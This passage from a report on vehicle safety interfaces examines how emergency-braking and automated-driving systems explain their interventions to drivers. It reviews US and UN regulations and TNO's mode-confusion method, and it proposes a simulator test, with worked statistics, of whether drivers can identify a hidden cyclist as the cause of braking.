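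Two smaller practices would be easy for carmakers to copy. TCAS announces "Clear of conflict" when the danger has passed, and if the command ends without that message, pilots keep watching for the other aircraft. A car could also announce when a hidden hazard has passed, so that the driver does not mistake another hazard for it and relax too early. Aircraft systems also have a fixed order of priority, with terrain warnings above TCAS and TCAS above air traffic control instructions. A car needs a similar order for when it detects a cyclist just as it reaches the limit of its automated steering, or the driver will hear two commands and have to choose.

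## What rules require and how to test an interface

Few drivers get the training that pilots do, so a car's own messages have to explain more. Regulators set a minimum for these messages, which for emergency braking is a warning that a collision is near. The carmaker decides whether to also tell the driver what the car has detected or where.

| Rule | Applies to | What the driver must receive | Status in December 2026 |
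|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 (US) | Emergency braking | A sound and a red crash symbol | Due from September 2029, with a delay to 2031 proposed |
| UN Regulation 152 | Emergency braking | A collision warning | In force, with a revision due by September 2028 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Steering and speed assistance that the driver supervises | Enough information to supervise it | In force since September 2024 |
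| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | A request to intervene | In force since 2021 |

### The same red symbol for a car and a child

The US standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a warning sound that has a pitch of at least 800 Hz, pulses 6 to 12 times a second and is 15 to 30 dB louder than the noise in the cabin. The warning symbol must be red, steady and close to the driver's forward line of sight.

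The standard's requirements for pedestrians refer to those for vehicles, so a driver may get an identical warning for a stopped car and a child. The standard doesn't require the warning to indicate a direction, and it sets no minimum time between the warning and the braking. The warning has to come before the braking for a vehicle ahead, but the two may start together for a pedestrian.

In one test, a child-sized dummy walks out at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars as the test car approaches at up to 50 km/h. If the parked cars are as close to the test car's path as the standard allows, simple geometry suggests that a driver doing 50 km/h would first see the dummy about 1.7 seconds before hitting it. The car passes if it gives the warning and avoids the dummy.

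Unless cruise control is on, the tester must release the accelerator within half a second of the warning or the start of braking. The driver's beliefs therefore cannot affect the result, and the procedure does not test what happens when a driver sees an empty road and presses the accelerator.

To check for false activation, a tester drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate and then between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's own braking. This limit applies only to braking, so a car that sounds a false warning at the plate can still pass.

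On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Carmakers sued over the standard in January 2025. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the case is still pending, and the head of the carmakers' association argues that the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and confuse drivers. He is right that stricter braking requirements can cause more false braking, but the standard leaves carmakers free to reduce the confusion by giving drivers a better message.

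### Europe's rules stop at the van

UN Regulation 152, as reproduced in the Australian Government's draft, defines a collision warning as a warning the system gives when it has detected an imminent forward collision. The definition does not mention the kind of hazard or its position.

The timing of the warning depends on the hazard. If the car is closing on a vehicle too fast to avoid a crash, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, provided the system can anticipate the collision that early. For a crossing pedestrian or cyclist, the warning may start at the same moment as the braking. The driver would then feel the brakes before having time to take in any message.

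These requirements for pedestrians and cyclists apply only under listed conditions. The person must be unobstructed, and a pedestrian must also be clearly separate from other objects, so a cyclist behind a van is not covered. In such a scene, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it works, but the regulation sets no particular warning time or speed reduction. The exclusion makes sense for a repeatable test, but drivers are most likely to blame the wrong object in these scenes.

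Carmakers must also design the system to minimise false warnings and avoid braking when no collision is imminent. They must show this in an assessment that includes a set list of false-reaction scenarios.

### Supervising a car without knowing its reasons

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Its introduction calls for "sufficient information to enable the driver to supervise the assistance provided". That could include the reason for a slowdown, since a driver who does not know the reason can hardly judge whether the slowdown is correct. But the introduction does not mention reasons, and a carmaker could argue that showing which functions are on is sufficient.

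According to the introduction, drivers need the regulation and also a common standard for messages and signals across manufacturers. For now, a driver who changes cars may have to learn new symbols.

These cars monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road. UNECE notes that such monitoring cannot directly detect whether the driver's mind is on the task. A driver carefully watching the wrong car would therefore count as attentive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, amendments proposed in April 2026 cover topics such as hands-on requests and gaze monitoring.

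Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in limited motorway conditions and ask the driver to take over when those conditions end. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) reports a drive near Düsseldorf by researchers at the Dutch institute TNO in a BMW 740d with such a system. As the car approached roadworks, the head-up display showed that the automated mode was "ending soon", without a reason or a countdown. The takeover request followed suddenly. TNO describes the system as complying with Regulation 157, so the regulation evidently lets manufacturers decide whether to show the reason.

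The driver could at least find the roadworks. Van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that a weak satellite signal or a degraded sensor, neither of which the driver can see, can also trigger a request.

Euro NCAP, the European consumer-testing programme, has no legal force, but carmakers compete for its stars. Its 2026 protocols cover safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. The crash-avoidance tests mainly measure whether a car avoids a target or how much it slows down, and a car can do well on them without the driver knowing why it braked. A rating programme can change its tests faster than governments can amend a regulation, so Euro NCAP would be a good place to try a test of whether drivers understand why the car intervened.

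### How evaluators look for misunderstandings

Van der Ploeg and colleagues developed a method that approval authorities could use. It adapts an engineering standard for finding dangers in systems that are working as designed. The evaluator first uses the owner's manual to diagram every exchange between the car and the driver. For each message, the evaluator asks whether the car sends it and whether the driver notices and understands it. A road test then checks the doubtful cases.

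The method focuses on mode confusion, a mismatch between what the driver thinks the automation is doing and what it is actually doing. Some mode confusion is misattribution. In one of TNO's examples, a driver thinks adaptive cruise control is slowing for traffic when the car is slowing because of a hill.

The road test revealed a problem that would have been hard to predict from the manual. The automated mode came on in slow traffic, but within seconds the traffic sped up and the car signalled the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor and nothing happened, because he was touching the steering wheel too lightly for the car to detect his grip. Regulation 157 allows the accelerator to end the automation only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could have sounded a prompt to grip the wheel.

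One drive can reveal a problem like this but cannot show how many drivers would have it. The TNO report reviews several ways to measure confusion, each with a weakness.

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Drivers may misread the questions, and ratings are subjective |
| Reaction times and errors | Tiredness or inattention can have the same effect |
| Eye tracking and heart rate | The equipment can interfere with normal behaviour |
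| Performance on a second task | It measures mental workload and only hints at confusion |
| Pausing the drive to ask questions | The interruption may change what the driver does next |

The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV paused drives in a virtual-reality simulator to ask participants which mode the car was in. A test for misattribution can use the same pause with a different question.

### A hidden trigger beside a visible decoy

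The test needs a real trigger that the driver cannot see and a decoy, a visible object that the driver could easily mistake for the cause. In the earlier street scene, the cyclist behind the van is the trigger, and the car ahead and the pedestrian at the kerb are decoys. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should remove each object from the car's input in turn to confirm that the car brakes for the cyclist and would not have braked for the decoys.

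The simulator pauses just after the car brakes, before the cyclist comes into view, and the screen goes blank so that the driver cannot search it for an answer. The researcher asks, "What did the car react to?" The driver should answer in their own words, because a list of options would suggest a hidden cyclist to someone who had not thought of one.

A driver who has just heard "Hidden cyclist" might repeat the words without believing them. As a second step, the driver could divide 100 points among the possible causes: the car ahead, the pedestrian, something hidden and a system fault. Someone who answers "a cyclist" but gives 70 points to a fault has heard the cue but not believed it.

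The pause prevents the driver from overriding the braking, so half of the drivers should continue until the event is over and answer the question then. Records of the pedals and steering would show whether they cancelled the braking, and eye tracking would show where they looked. If a driver names the car ahead, looks only at that car and steers around it, the answer, eye tracking and steering support one another. A glance at the van, however, does not prove that a driver suspected a cyclist behind it.

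If every trial had a hidden cyclist, a driver could get a perfect score by always answering that there was one. A set of 12 trials could prevent this.

| Trials | What happens | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The car brakes for a hidden cyclist, with decoys in view | The cyclist |
| 3 | The car brakes for the car ahead, with nobody behind the van | The car ahead |
| 2 | The car mistakes a reflection for a cyclist | A system error |
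| 1 | The car brakes for a steel plate on the road | The plate |
| 2 | The car does not brake | No question |

In trials where the car mistakes a reflection for a cyclist, the interface should give the same wrong message it would give on the road. Researchers should score these trials separately because the driver may have no way to detect the error. In the steel plate trial, borrowed from the US standard, the driver can see what caused the error.

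Asking the question also teaches drivers to look for hidden causes, so the first event should be a hidden cyclist for everyone, with the other trials in random order. The answer to that first event is the best guide to what an unprepared driver would think, and the later answers show how quickly drivers learn. A second session some weeks later, on a different street, would show whether drivers had learned that the car can detect hidden road users or had only remembered the van.

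### Forty drivers with each interface

Attribution accuracy is the share of drivers who name the real trigger:

p = drivers who name the real trigger / drivers asked

Suppose 40 drivers use interface A, which has only a chime and a red crash symbol. Another 40 use interface B, which adds the words "Hidden cyclist" and an icon of a bicycle behind a van. In this invented example, 12 drivers with A and 26 with B name the cyclist after the first event. An approximate 95% confidence interval for each group is:

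p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For interface A, this is 0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/40), or 0.30 ± 0.14.

| Interface | Named the cyclist | Attribution accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: chime and crash symbol | 12 of 40 | 30% | 16% to 44% |
| B: adds "Hidden cyclist" and icon | 26 of 40 | 65% | 50% to 80% |

The interval for the difference combines the uncertainty of both groups:

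0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.65 × 0.35/40) = 0.35 ± 0.20

Interface B therefore improves accuracy by somewhere between 15 and 55 percentage points. The researchers could be fairly confident that B is better, but they would not know by how much. Even with B, 14 of the 40 drivers failed to name the cyclist.

Forty drivers per group are too few to detect a smaller improvement reliably. If 20 drivers had been right with interface A, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with an interval from −6 to 36. The researchers would need about 170 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

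Giving each driver four hidden-cyclist trials would not solve this, even though it would produce 160 answers for each interface. A driver who blames the car ahead once is likely to do so again, so the answers are not independent, and the formula would make the interval too narrow. The simplest solution is to compare only the first answers and analyse learning separately.

The formula also fails when the proportion is at or near 0% or 100%. If all 40 drivers were right, it would give an interval of zero width, implying that no driver could ever be wrong. The Wilson interval works better in such cases and gives 91% to 100% here.

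The error trials can change how the researchers interpret interface B. Suppose 24 of its 40 drivers also name a cyclist when the car has reacted to a reflection. They would be nearly as likely to believe the message when it was false (60%) as when it was true (65%). Drivers would have learned from the interface to accept the car's messages, which helps only when those messages are correct.

### Faster, more useful, more trusted and still wrong

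Researchers usually compare interfaces by response time, rated usefulness or trust. All of these can improve while drivers go on blaming the wrong object.

A driver can respond quickly to the wrong hazard. If a louder chime and the words "Obstacle ahead" make drivers brake 0.3 seconds sooner when a cyclist is hidden from view, they may be braking for the car in front. The result would still look like a success, because braking is the right response to either hazard. The mistake would show up only when the two hazards call for different actions.

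A warning can be useful even when attribution accuracy is low. Every driver who received Renault's warning at the stopped bus appreciated it, but its attribution accuracy would have been no better than about 50%.

Trust depends on whether the explanation seems reasonable to the driver, and a wrong explanation often does. A driver who wrongly thinks the car braked for the vehicle ahead may conclude that the car is pleasantly cautious. Trust can rise while a car keeps missing hazards, as it did in Wang and colleagues' simulator. It can also fall when a driver learns the car's limits, as may have happened in Körber and colleagues' experiment. A change in trust is therefore weak evidence of what the driver thinks happened.

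Attribution accuracy does not show whether drivers understood the intervention in time to act on it. A driver may correctly name the cyclist a few seconds after pressing the accelerator. Researchers should therefore also report how many correct interventions drivers cancelled. If interface B raised accuracy from 30% to 65% but drivers cancelled the braking just as often, the cue probably came too late or the drivers did not believe it. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by checking when drivers pressed the accelerator and how many points they gave to a system fault.
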